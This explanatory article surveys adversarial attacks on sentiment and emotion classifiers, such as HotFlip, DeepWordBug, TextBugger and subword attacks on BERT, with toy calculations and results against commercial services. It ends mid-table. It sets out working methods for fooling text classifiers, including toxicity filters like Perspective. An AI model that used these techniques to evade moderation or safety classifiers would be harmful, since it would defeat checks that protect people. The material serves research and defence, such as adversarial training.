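# Adversarial attacks on sentiment and emotion classifiers

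## How a classifier reads text and what counts as an attack

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text by its polarity, usually positive, negative or neutral. An emotion classifier labels a text with one or more emotions, such as anger or joy. An adversarial attack on either program is a deliberate change to the text that makes the program give the wrong label, although a human reader would still give the original one. The change can be as small as a single character.

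Sentiment classifiers are mostly used where there is more text than people have time to read. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) lists brand monitoring, market research, customer feedback, product recommendation and social media analytics among their uses. A label may apply to a whole document, one sentence, or one aspect of a product. When labels apply to aspects, a review that praises a phone's camera and complains about its battery gets two.

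Emotion classifiers have similar uses but finer categories. In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026) sort reviews by emotion to help developers decide which problems to deal with first. In *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) list healthcare, the digital humanities and dialogue systems as other areas of use. They ran a competition in more than 30 languages in which programs had to judge separately whether a short text expressed joy, sadness, fear, anger, surprise or disgust.

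The labels in that competition were based on readers' impressions. Muhammad and colleagues asked annotators which emotion most people would believe the speaker felt, and counted an emotion as present when at least two annotators had marked it and its average intensity, on a scale from 0 to 3, was above 0.5. Even the best English entries made mistakes on unaltered text. They reached a macro F-score of 0.823, which is the average across emotions of a score between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed and false labels. Only mistakes beyond those a classifier already makes on unaltered text can therefore be attributed to an attack.

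### From characters to a label

A computer stores the sentence "The film was terrible" as 21 characters, each with a number in Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to the characters of the world's scripts. Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, describe a pipeline in which the document then goes through preprocessing and indexing, which turns it into numbers, before it reaches the model.

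The first step is cleaning, which typically puts everything in lower case and converts variant forms of a character into one standard form. Hugging Face's *Components*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, describes this step as optional, but leaving it out can reduce accuracy. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers, the components that cut text into units, and gave them multiple-choice questions in plain and in altered spelling. When the questions used decorative Unicode lettering, such as letters inside circles, the models lost 53% of their accuracy on average. One model lost only 11%, which Altıntaş and colleagues attribute to its cleaning step, because it turns decorated letters back into plain ones.

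The tokenizer then splits the cleaned sentence into "the", "film", "was" and "terrible" and replaces each unit with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The result might be 5, 812, 14, 2907 (invented values). The model converts each number into a vector of values learned in training and uses these vectors to compute a score for each label. It outputs the label with the highest score.

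The model may be anything from a simple weighted sum to a neural network with billions of parameters. The team that ranked first in 20 of the 28 languages in the main track of the 2025 competition combined several large language models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Whatever the model, the lookup comes first and replaces the spelling with numbers. If the vocabulary contains whole words, "terrible" and "terribly" are two unrelated numbers until training gives them similar vectors.

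### Words the vocabulary lacks

The oldest kind of vocabulary is a list of whole words, usually the most frequent ones in the training text. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021), a history of tokenization, describes how developers traditionally handled words outside the list. They replaced rare words in the training data with a single placeholder, the unknown token, and the finished system used the same placeholder for any word not on its list. Some systems drop such words instead. Pajola and Conti use the sentence "Liam meets Noel" to illustrate the information lost when a placeholder is used. If neither name is on the list, both become the same token, and later stages of the system cannot distinguish them.

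An invented classifier shows how an attacker can use this. It splits text at spaces, adds up one weight per word, and then adds a constant bias of +0.5. If the resulting score is below zero, it labels the text negative. The word "terrible" has a weight of −3, while the other three words and any unknown token have a weight of 0.

$$\text{"The film was terrible"}: \quad 0+0+0-3+0.5=-2.5$$

$$\text{"The film was terr.ible"}: \quad 0+0+0+0+0.5=+0.5$$

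The inserted dot makes "terr.ible" an unknown word, so the lookup discards it along with its weight of −3, and the label changes from negative to positive. The classifier still adds the remaining weights correctly. A cleaning rule that deletes dots inside words would have stopped the attack, but it would also have turned "3.5 stars" into "35 stars".

The result depends on the bias as much as on the dot. If the bias had been −0.5, the altered sentence would have scored −0.5 and stayed negative. When only one word in a sentence carries weight, erasing that word leaves only the bias. The same trick therefore fails on "The film was wonderful". If "wonderful" has a weight of +3, the score falls from 3.5 to 0.5 and the label stays positive.

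*Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) reports a 2017 experiment by Hosseini on Perspective, a service from Google and Jigsaw that rates how toxic a comment is. Putting a dot or a space inside a toxic word, or swapping two of its letters, lowered the rating.

Most current models instead use subwords, which are pieces of words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a subword vocabulary, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as one piece and rarer words as several, so how a word is split depends on the training text. Altıntaş and colleagues remark that a tokenizer built from web pages full of the typo "teh" may well have a piece for it, while one built from edited prose probably doesn't.

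BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, is the target in many attack papers and uses a subword tokenizer called WordPiece. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how WordPiece splits text at spaces and punctuation, then repeatedly takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the remaining word. The name "johanson" becomes "johan" and "son". In the toy attack, WordPiece would instead split "terr.ible" at the dot, giving the model "terr", the dot and "ible", or still smaller pieces. The model would receive some information, but little of what it had learned about "terrible", and whether the label changed would depend on what it had learned about those pieces in training.

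Subword tokenizers can still produce unknown tokens. If WordPiece can't match part of a word to any piece in its vocabulary, it discards the pieces it has already found and marks the whole word as unknown. A single character missing from the vocabulary can therefore prevent the classifier from seeing the whole word. Some tokenizers avoid this with byte fallback. Their vocabulary includes all 256 possible byte values, so they can represent any character as a sequence of bytes.

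A character or byte vocabulary takes that idea to its limit. ByT5, a model that works on bytes, has a vocabulary of only 259 entries. It receives "terr.ible" as the same eight letters with a dot among them. But sequences become longer, and the four-word example becomes 21 units. In training runs by Altıntaş and colleagues, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's tokenizer and about 471 gigabytes with that of Google's Gemma-2.

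Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens change when text is corrupted. With a tenth of the text corrupted, each replaced character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while each deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They then trained one character-level model and three subword models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. When each character had a 10% chance of being replaced, the character-level model kept 70% of its score and the subword models kept 49 to 55%.

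The advantage is less clear in *TokSuite*. On English spelling and grammar errors, the ByT5 version lost 4% of its accuracy, against an average of 11% for all fourteen models, but on English noise (typing errors, scanning errors, stray spaces) it lost 14%, against an average of 15%. Increasing model size helped little. Three models with the same tokenizer and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22% across all the alterations. These comparisons concern sentence similarity and question answering rather than sentiment, and no adversary chose the edits. The figures probably understate what a deliberate edit can do, because random damage falls mostly on words that do not decide the label, while an attacker would target a word like "terrible". They still support the claim that the tokenizer is itself a weak point.

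### The attacker's problem

Comparing attacks requires a measure of how much the attacker has changed the text. The usual measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. In examples from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo". Swapping two neighbouring letters, a common typing error, counts as 2 edits.

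Write $S$ for the original text, $y$ for its correct label and $f(S)$ for the list of scores that the model gives to the labels. Let $\mathcal{S}_k(S)$ be the set of all texts within edit distance $k$ of $S$. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{S' \in \mathcal{S}_k(S)} \mathcal{L}\big(f(S'),\,y\big),$$

that is, the text in this set on which the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of its error, is greatest. Several loss functions would do. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the gap between the best wrong label and the right one:

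$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(S'),y\big)=\max_{\hat y\neq y} f(S')_{\hat y}-f(S')_{y}.$$

The gap is negative while the right label has the highest score. Once it reaches zero, a wrong label's score has matched the right label's and the attack has succeeded. If we read the toy classifier's score as the positive label's score minus the negative label's, the loss equals that score, and the dot raises it from −2.5 to +0.5. A model is $k$-robust at $S$ if its label stays the same on every text in $\mathcal{S}_k(S)$.

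The formula limits the number of edits, on the assumption that $y$ is still correct afterwards. A single deletion can make that assumption false, as in Pajola and Conti's example of "I hate you" becoming "I ate you". An adversarial example in the full sense must also leave a human reader's label unchanged.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Suppose an emotion classifier gives an angry message scores of 2.1 for anger, 1.4 for sadness and −0.3 for joy (again invented). An untargeted attacker has to close a gap of 0.7, because sadness is the highest-scoring wrong label, while an attacker who wants "joy" has to close a gap of 2.4. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same. Where a classifier can assign several emotions at once, as in the 2025 competition, each emotion is a separate yes-or-no decision with its own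 gap.

The obvious way to solve the problem is to try every text in the set, which works when only one edit is allowed. "The film was terrible" has 21 characters and 22 gaps before, between and after them, so there are 43 places to make a change. Each place allows at most 96 choices, the 95 printable characters of a plain English keyboard plus deletion, which gives at most 4,128 candidates. (The exact number, including the original, is 4,064, because different edits sometimes give the same text. For example, deleting either "r" of "terrible" leaves "terible".) Each further edit multiplies the bound by more than four thousand.

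| Edits allowed | Candidate texts, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,128 |
| 2 | about 18 million |
| 3 | about 80 billion |
| 4 | about 380 trillion |

At a thousand candidates a second, testing every way to make three edits to this short sentence would take about two and a half years. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention longer texts, news items of up to 844 characters, for which a single edit already allows about 162,000 candidates.

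Text classifiers are harder to attack than image classifiers because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can repeatedly add a tiny amount to every pixel in whichever direction raises the loss. In text, as Pajola and Conti put it, adding 1 to "dog" means nothing. The smallest possible change is one character, and a reader may notice it. The vectors inside the model are continuous, and an attacker can compute which way to push them, but the resulting point usually corresponds to no character or word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best change is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, a mathematically well-behaved class, which means that no known method always finds it in reasonable time. In practice, attackers therefore accept a good answer, and their methods differ mainly in how they choose which few candidates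 to try.

That choice depends on what the attacker can observe. Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, make the usual distinction between white-box and black-box attacks. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradient, which indicates how a slight change in each input value would affect the loss. In a black-box attack, the adversary can only submit texts and see the model's output. Huq and Pervin regard the black-box case as the realistic one, and it is for a commercial service whose owner keeps the model private.

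Black-box attackers pay for each query to a commercial classifier, and sending thousands of nearly identical sentences from one account may attract attention. If the service returns scores, the attacker can see that an edit moved the gap from −2.5 to −1.9 and build on that edit. If it returns only the label, the attacker can't tell whether any edit helped until one changes the label.

### What the experiments measure

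Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that a classifier labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of those correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack changes 720 of those labels to wrong ones. Clean accuracy is 90% and the attack success rate is 80%. The other 180 labels are still correct, so accuracy under attack is 18%. Dividing the 720 by all 1,000 reviews would give a success rate of 72%, so two papers can report different rates for the same result if they use different denominators.

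Attack success rate and clean accuracy mean little separately. A program that answers "negative" to everything has an attack success rate of zero, because no edit can change its answer. But its clean accuracy would be about one half on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Evidence that a defence works therefore has to include its effect on clean accuracy as well.

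An attack can also reach a high success rate by rewriting texts heavily, so careful papers report the average edit distance as well. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran two older attacks that replace whole words, GBDA and TextFooler, against a BERT model that sorts news by topic. GBDA succeeded on 42% of the texts with an average edit distance of about 18, and TextFooler succeeded on 79% with an average of about 53. Which attack is stronger depends on how much change counts as small. Many papers also report a similarity score, in which a separate language model estimates how close the altered text is in meaning to the original, and a measure of the effort required, either the number of queries or the time per text.

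All these success rates are lower bounds on a classifier's weakness. A failed attack has tried only some of the candidates within its limit, perhaps a few thousand out of billions, and a better search might have found one that works. Certified accuracy gives an upper bound on the weakness, because it counts only the texts that the classifier labels correctly and whose label is proven not to change under any edit within a stated limit.

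## HotFlip: choosing character edits with the model's gradients

Trying every edit soon becomes impossible, so an attacker needs a quick way to guess which edits would do the most damage. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a white-box attack on character-level models, uses the classifier's gradient to make this guess. A shorter version with some new experiments appeared at a conference (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018).

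### Scoring every replacement at once

A character-level model receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The current character's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing a character $a$ with $b$ changes only two entries, setting the entry for $a$ to 0 and the entry for $b$ to 1.

The gradient gives a rate of change in the loss for each entry at each position. If the rates stayed constant over the whole step from 0 to 1, replacing $a$ with $b$ at position $i$ would change the loss by

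$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i^{(a)}},$$

where $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for character $b$ at that position. One forward pass, which computes the scores, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, supply all the entries. After that, the attacker can rank every possible replacement by subtraction. In one sample that Ebrahimi and colleagues used, the texts averaged 44 characters and the alphabet had 80 symbols, which makes about 3,500 replacements per text. Without the gradient, each would need its own forward pass.

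Suppose a character-level classifier correctly labels "The film was bad" as negative, with a loss of −0.8. As before, the label changes when the loss reaches zero. (Ebrahimi and colleagues use a different loss, the log-loss, but the ranking works the same way.) These are invented gradient entries for the last word, with an alphabet of five letters:

| Position | a | b | d | v | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
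| 1 (now "b") | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 (now "a") | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 (now "d") | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

The best of the twelve replacements appears to be "bzd", with an estimated gain of 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, followed by "dad" with 0.9 and "vad" with 0.7. HotFlip would skip "dad", because Ebrahimi and colleagues ruled out edits that produce another word in the vocabulary. Such edits are more likely to change the meaning.

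### Insertions, deletions and several edits

An insertion pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so Ebrahimi and colleagues treat it as a series of replacements. The model reserves a fixed number of places for each word and fills the unused ones with a padding symbol. To turn "bad" into "bvad", the "a" becomes "v", the "d" becomes "a" and the first padding symbol becomes "d". The estimated gain is the sum of the three differences. The first two, from the table, are 0.6 and −0.2, so if the third is 0.5, the total is 0.9. A deletion works the same way, with the characters moving left.

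The total for a long run of replacements sums more terms than the total for a single one, so the raw totals are not comparable. Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each total by $\sqrt{2N}$, where $N$ is the number of replacements. The insertion then scores 0.9/√6, or about 0.37, and falls behind "vad", which scores 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. The correction may not matter much in practice, since Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tried two such corrections in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* and found they had little effect.

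Each edit changes the text and makes the old gradient out of date, so a greedy search applies the best edit, computes a new gradient and repeats. A beam search keeps several partly edited texts at each step, say the best ten. It computes a gradient for each, scores every possible next edit by adding its estimated gain to those of the earlier edits, and again keeps the best ten. The search ends when the label changes or the attacker runs out of allowed edits. With a beam of ten, three edits need at most 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Measuring the true loss of every candidate instead would take up to about 106,000 forward passes on a text of 44 characters.

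Beam search also makes up for some of the damage when the first choice is wrong, as it often is.

### Where the estimate misleads

The gradient describes the loss at the current text, but a replacement is a jump to a different one. Let $t$ run from 0, the old character's vector, to 1, the new one's, and suppose that the loss along the way is

$$\text{"bzd"}: \; -0.8+1.1t-0.9t^2 \qquad\qquad \text{"vad"}: \; -0.8+0.7t+0.3t^2$$

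The slopes at $t=0$ are 1.1 and 0.7, the same as the estimates in the table. At $t=1$, "bzd" has a loss of −0.6 and the label is still negative, while "vad" has a loss of +0.2 and the label has changed. The attack would therefore have changed the wrong letter first. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which describes a search for tokens that language models handle badly, attributes the errors of such methods to the same cause, which is that the approximation is less accurate farther from its starting point.

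Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou checked the estimate on a model that translates from German. They applied the highest-ranked replacement to every word and compared the predicted rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean an identical order. The estimate does worse when there are more options. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) applied it to whole tokens in document search systems, with vocabularies of tens of thousands of entries. The best swap ranked first by gradient 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time.

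For an attacker, the speed of gradient estimates can compensate for their inexactness. The 2017 preprint compares a beam search that uses true losses with a wider beam search that uses gradient estimates, on 100 texts. Both eventually fooled the classifier on every text. The true-loss search needed only one edit for 59% of the texts, compared with 34% for the gradient search, which made one more edit on average. But the gradient search's one-edit attacks took 0.11 seconds, compared with 10.3 for the true-loss search, and its attacks with three or more edits took 2.7 seconds, compared with 705.

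A compromise is to shortlist edits with the gradient and then run the model on the shortlist. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) did this on toxic comments. The average number of replacements fell from 4.5 to 3.2, but the attack took almost three times as long.

### The test on news topics

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran their main character-level test on a news classifier, a CharCNN-LSTM, which builds a vector for each word from its characters and then processes the word vectors in order. They trained it on 120,000 items from AG's News, a collection with four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and tested it on 7,600 others. It misclassified 8.27% of unaltered items. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters in an item and kept ten candidates in its beam.

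Using replacements alone, HotFlip had a success rate of 98.16%, which left the classifier right on fewer than 2% of all items. In a separate run on a tenth of the test set, Ebrahimi and colleagues used all three kinds of edit and counted an attack as successful only if the model's confidence in the wrong label was at least 90%. More than 90% of the attacks still succeeded. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label of a report on Soweto's 100th birthday from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%.

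That example makes the attack look a little easier than it usually was. On average, HotFlip changed 4.18% of the characters just to get a wrong label with 50% confidence, which would be about eight edits in a 200-character text. According to the preprint, only 30% of the successful attacks needed just one or two edits.

The same number of random changes fooled the model on only 2.7% of the items, and a beam search guided by random numbers instead of the gradient fooled it on 6.2%.

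To test whether people could still identify the topic, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave 600 news items to Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, with at least three workers per item. The classifier had labelled all the originals correctly, but HotFlip had altered half of them so that the classifier mislabelled them. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones. This drop is small, but topic is relatively easy to recognise because a news item usually contains several words that indicate it. The researchers did not test whether readers still recognise a feeling when the altered word is the one that expresses it.

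Because HotFlip is fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could also use it for adversarial training. For each training text, they computed one gradient and made the highest-ranked replacements all at once, changing up to 20% of the characters. They then attacked the resulting model with the full beam search and compared it with models trained in other ways.

| Training | Errors on unaltered text | Attack success rate |
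|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip replacements | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits helped most, and it slightly raised clean accuracy. Calculated from these figures, accuracy under attack rose from about 2% to about 28%, so the classifier still misclassified most attacked texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the mismatch between the quick attack used in training and the stronger search used in the test. They tested the defence only against replacements, not insertions or deletions.

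In the translation study, training a French-to-English model on gradient-chosen edits also helped it with other errors, though unevenly. Its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, rose from 12.1 to 31.2 on text with keyboard typos, which its training had not included, but only from 4.8 to 7.8 on text with heavier random noise. For comparison, the ordinary model scored 37.5 on clean text.

### The test on sentiment

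HotFlip's sentiment experiment replaced words, not characters. It attacked a convolutional network trained on SST film-review sentences. Each one-hot vector stood for a whole word, so the same subtraction ranked word replacements. Replacing "good" with "bad" should change the label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. They also left very common words such as "the" unchanged.

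With these restrictions, Ebrahimi, Lowd and colleagues found 41 adversarial examples with one or two replaced words, by their count 2% of the sentences that the model had labelled correctly. One came from a negative review that calls *Enigma* a good name for such an obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" made the label positive. They write on the conference poster for *HotFlip* that the word-level attack fails in most cases.

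The preprint includes a second sentiment test that the published version leaves out. The attack used the gradient to choose one word and replaced it with the unknown token, as in the "terr.ible" trick. It succeeded on 22.1% of the sentences, and on 9.2% after adversarial training with unknown tokens. This is the closest HotFlip comes to a character attack on sentiment, but nobody searched for actual misspellings or showed them to readers.

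### Why character-level models are brittle

A word-level model represents every unknown word with the same token, but a character-level model computes a vector for any string. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that this makes the vector space denser, so a small edit can move a word's vector close to that of a different word. In their news classifier, for example, "loral", altered from "local", lay closest to "moral" and "coral", and "owered", from "lowered", lay closest to "powered" and "empowered".

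If Ebrahimi and colleagues are right, an attack may make a character-level model treat the edited word as a different word, rather than just erasing the original, because the network that turns spellings into word vectors fails. The evidence is thin, though. They published only eight examples, chosen because the original word was no longer among the five nearest neighbours, and they did not measure how closely packed the word vectors are in other kinds of model. Later attacks on subword models did comparable damage, so character-level input can't fully explain it.

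### Attacks without character gradients

HotFlip needs the model's gradients with respect to its input characters. Keeping these gradients private protects a model less than it seems to. Gil and colleagues trained their own toxicity classifier, ran HotFlip against it, and taught a second network to imitate the edits. The second network's edits moved 42% of 136 toxic comments out of the "toxic" range on Google's Perspective service, though the team had no access to Perspective's gradients. Other attackers don't use gradients and instead query the model to find damaging misspellings.

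The second requirement rules out a direct attack on BERT and most current models. They receive numbers that represent subwords, so an attacker can't read a gradient for a single letter such as "b".

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, got round this by replacing pieces instead of letters. Their attack uses the gradient to find the most influential words and splits each into at least three pieces. It keeps the first and last pieces and searches for a substitute for the middle one. During the search, it represents the middle piece as a weighted mixture of all the pieces in the vocabulary, so the attacker can use the gradient to adjust the weights gradually. Two penalties favour pieces that look like the original and have the same length.

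This attack provides the sentiment evidence that HotFlip lacks. BERT's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 4.0% on Yelp reviews and from 93.0% to 5.4% on IMDB film reviews, with average edit distances of 18.5 and 23.4. In one Yelp review, a fan writes that the Steelers "still rock with six rings, baby". The attack changed these words to "robk", "riigs" and "bacy", and changed "stating" to "staging", a real word, which turned the predicted label negative. Retokenizing the finished text split 31.2% of the altered words differently than planned, but this caused only 3% of attacks to fail.

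Readers had more trouble with these texts than with HotFlip's news items. Their accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 91.2% to 82.2%, and they spotted most of the altered words. The attack may therefore have succeeded on some reviews by making their sentiment unclear to people too, but this nine-point drop is small compared with the classifier's drop of more than ninety points.

In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) list character edits first and then use gradients to select the most damaging variants, so they don't need a gradient on the characters themselves. They use this method to train models rather than attack them. The original HotFlip could still target models that read raw bytes, which researchers continue to build, such as the one in *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026).

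## DeepWordBug and TextBugger: misspellings found by querying the model

Most black-box attacks that use misspellings work in two steps. The attacker has no access to gradients, so they first remove or mask each word in turn and rank the words by how much the current label's score falls. They then misspell the highest-ranked words.

### How DeepWordBug ranks words

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, described an early attack of this kind, DeepWordBug. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the words of a text and $F$ the model's score for the label it gives to the whole text. They propose four scores for the importance of a word $x_i$:

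$$\text{Replace-1}(x_i)=F(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n)-F(x_1,\dots,x_i',\dots,x_n)$$

$$\text{Head}(x_i)=F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},x_i)-F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

$$\text{Tail}(x_i)=F(x_i,x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)-F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

$$\text{Combined}(x_i)=\text{Head}(x_i)+\lambda\,\text{Tail}(x_i)$$

In the replace-1 score, $x_i'$ is the unknown token. An attacker who can only submit text gets the same effect by typing a nonsense word in place of $x_i$. The tail score has weight $\lambda$.

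For the toy classifier that adds up word weights, replace-1, head and tail all give "terrible" an importance of 3 in "The film was terrible" and every other word 0. The scores can differ when the effect of one word depends on another. In "The film was not terrible", the head score for "not" is computed without "terrible", and the tail score for "terrible" is computed without "not". The combined score uses the words on both sides, but it needs about two queries per word, while replace-1 needs one.

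DeepWordBug then edits each top-ranked word by swapping two neighbouring letters ("Team" becomes "Taem"), replacing a random letter ("Texm"), deleting one ("Tem") or inserting one ("Tezam"). Gao and colleagues consider it unlikely that such an edit produces another real word, because there are about 8 billion strings of seven letters and a typical vocabulary has at most 50,000 words. This argument is weaker for short words, since "bad" is one letter away from "dad", "bed" and "bat".

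The attack works down the ranking until it reaches its edit limit. It doesn't query the model again between edits, so it can't stop early or undo an edit that didn't help.

### What 30 edits did to review classifiers

Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight datasets, four of Amazon or Yelp reviews and four of news, encyclopedia entries, questions and emails. They attacked a word-level LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the words in order, both forwards and backwards) and a character-level convolutional network. The attack could make up to 30 edits per text. The table gives the models' accuracy after the attack on the two datasets with only positive and negative labels.

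| Words chosen by | Word-level, Amazon | Word-level, Yelp | Character-level, Amazon | Character-level, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 95.5% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Chance | 93.9% | 95.4% | 93.4% | 91.2% |
| Gradient | 86.9% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 84.8% |
| Replace-1 | 40.7% | 37.8% | 46.4% | 42.8% |
| Head | 58.5% | 70.2% | 91.6% | 86.5% |
| Tail | 42.6% | 34.5% | 70.9% | 71.9% |
| Combined | 36.2% | 46.2% | 73.5% | 71.1% |

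Misspelling random words had almost no effect, so the attack works because of how it ranks words. Surprisingly, ranking words by the size of the gradient, which requires white-box access, worked much worse than replace-1. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. This is probably because the gradient only estimates the effect of a replacement, while replace-1 measures it. The same problem caused HotFlip's error in the "bzd" example.

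The head and tail scores were designed for recurrent networks, and on the character-level network they fell far behind replace-1.

Gao and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 68% for the word-level model and 48% for the character-level one. These are shares of the original accuracy, not percentage points, and each comes from the scoring method that did best on that model. On Yelp, for example, the tail score reduced the word-level model's accuracy from 95.9% to 34.5%, a drop of 61 percentage points, or 64% of the original.

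The word-level model failed at the vocabulary lookup. The type of edit made little difference because nearly every misspelling became the same unknown token, and vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words gave similar results. But the unknown token can favor one class. In the email dataset, 70% of its occurrences were in spam, so it was easier to get ordinary email classified as spam than the reverse. The toy classifier's bias similarly made "terrible" easier to attack than "wonderful".

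The evidence is weaker because the attack changes so much of the text. The average Amazon review in this test has 83 words, so 30 misspelled words are more than a third of it. Gao and colleagues believe most readers would still understand the texts, but they didn't test this. One of their altered emails begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an", which is readable but obviously misspelled.

### TextBugger: trying several misspellings and keeping the best

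DeepWordBug chooses its misspellings without testing how each one affects the model's output. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tries up to five changes to each word it targets and keeps the one that most reduces the model's confidence in the original label. On long texts, it uses fewer queries by finding the important sentences first and then the important words within them.

The attacker first submits each sentence separately. Sentences that get a different label from the whole text drop out, and the attacker ranks the others by the model's confidence. Within the top sentence, the importance of a word $w_j$ is the fall in the score when it is missing:

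$$C(w_j)=F(w_1,\dots,w_m)-F(w_1,\dots,w_{j-1},w_{j+1},\dots,w_m).$$

Starting with the most important word, TextBugger then tries these changes, which Li and colleagues call bugs:

- a space inside the word, if it has fewer than six letters ("aw ful");
- a deleted letter, but never the first or last ("clichs");
- two neighbouring inner letters swapped, if the word has more than four letters ("fooilsh");
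- a character replaced with a similar-looking one or a neighbour on the keyboard ("terrib1e");
- a whole word replaced with one of its five nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors ("silly" for "foolish").

After each change, the attacker compares the altered text with the original. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network, turns each text into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors $p$ and $q$:

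$$\text{similarity}=\frac{p\cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}.$$

If this drops to 0.8 or below, the attack fails. Otherwise it continues word by word until the label changes or no words are left.

A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two texts have the same sentiment. Li and colleagues found that in word2vec, a common set of word vectors, the nearest neighbour of "worst" can be "better", because the two words occur in similar contexts. They used a different set of vectors for their word replacements, but a sentence encoder may also rate texts with opposite sentiments as similar.

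### One review, step by step

Suppose a classifier gives this review a negativity score of 0.91, where anything above 0.5 means negative: "We saw it on Friday. The acting is awful and the plot is dull. The music is lovely." All the scores here are invented.

Submitted separately, the three sentences score 0.55, 0.97 and 0.04. The third counts as positive and is discarded, and the second is ranked first. Removing "awful" lowers the review's score from 0.91 to 0.62, so the word's importance is 0.29. The importance of "dull" is 0.13, and that of each of the other seven words is at most 0.02.

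The attacker begins with "awful" and, with the best version in place, goes on to "dull":

| Change | "awful" | Score | "dull" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | aw ful | 0.57 | du ll | 0.44 |
| Deletion | awul | 0.63 | dll | 0.45 |
| Swap | afwul | 0.63 | (too short) | – |
| Similar character | awfu1 | 0.63 | du1l | 0.41 |
| Similar word | terrible | 0.93 | boring | 0.60 |

Changing "awful" to "aw ful" lowers the negative score most, but the review is still classified as negative. Also changing "dull" to "du1l" lowers the score to 0.41, and the label changes to positive. If the similarity is still 0.9, the attack has succeeded with an edit distance of 2.

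The attack took 22 queries: one for the whole review, three for the sentences, nine for the words and nine for the changes. Trying every single-character edit to the much shorter "The film was terrible" would have taken about 4,000.

### The tests on commercial services

In 2018, Li and colleagues ran TextBugger against nine online sentiment services and fastText, a classifier that Facebook offered for download. They used film reviews from IMDB, which average 216 words, and shorter ones from Rotten Tomatoes, which average 32. These are the IMDB results for the services of four large companies:

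| Service | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Words changed | Seconds per review | DeepWordBug's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 33 | 43.6% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 99 | 34.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 5.7% | 23 | 56.3% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 75.3% | 100% | 1.2% | 5 | 68.1% |

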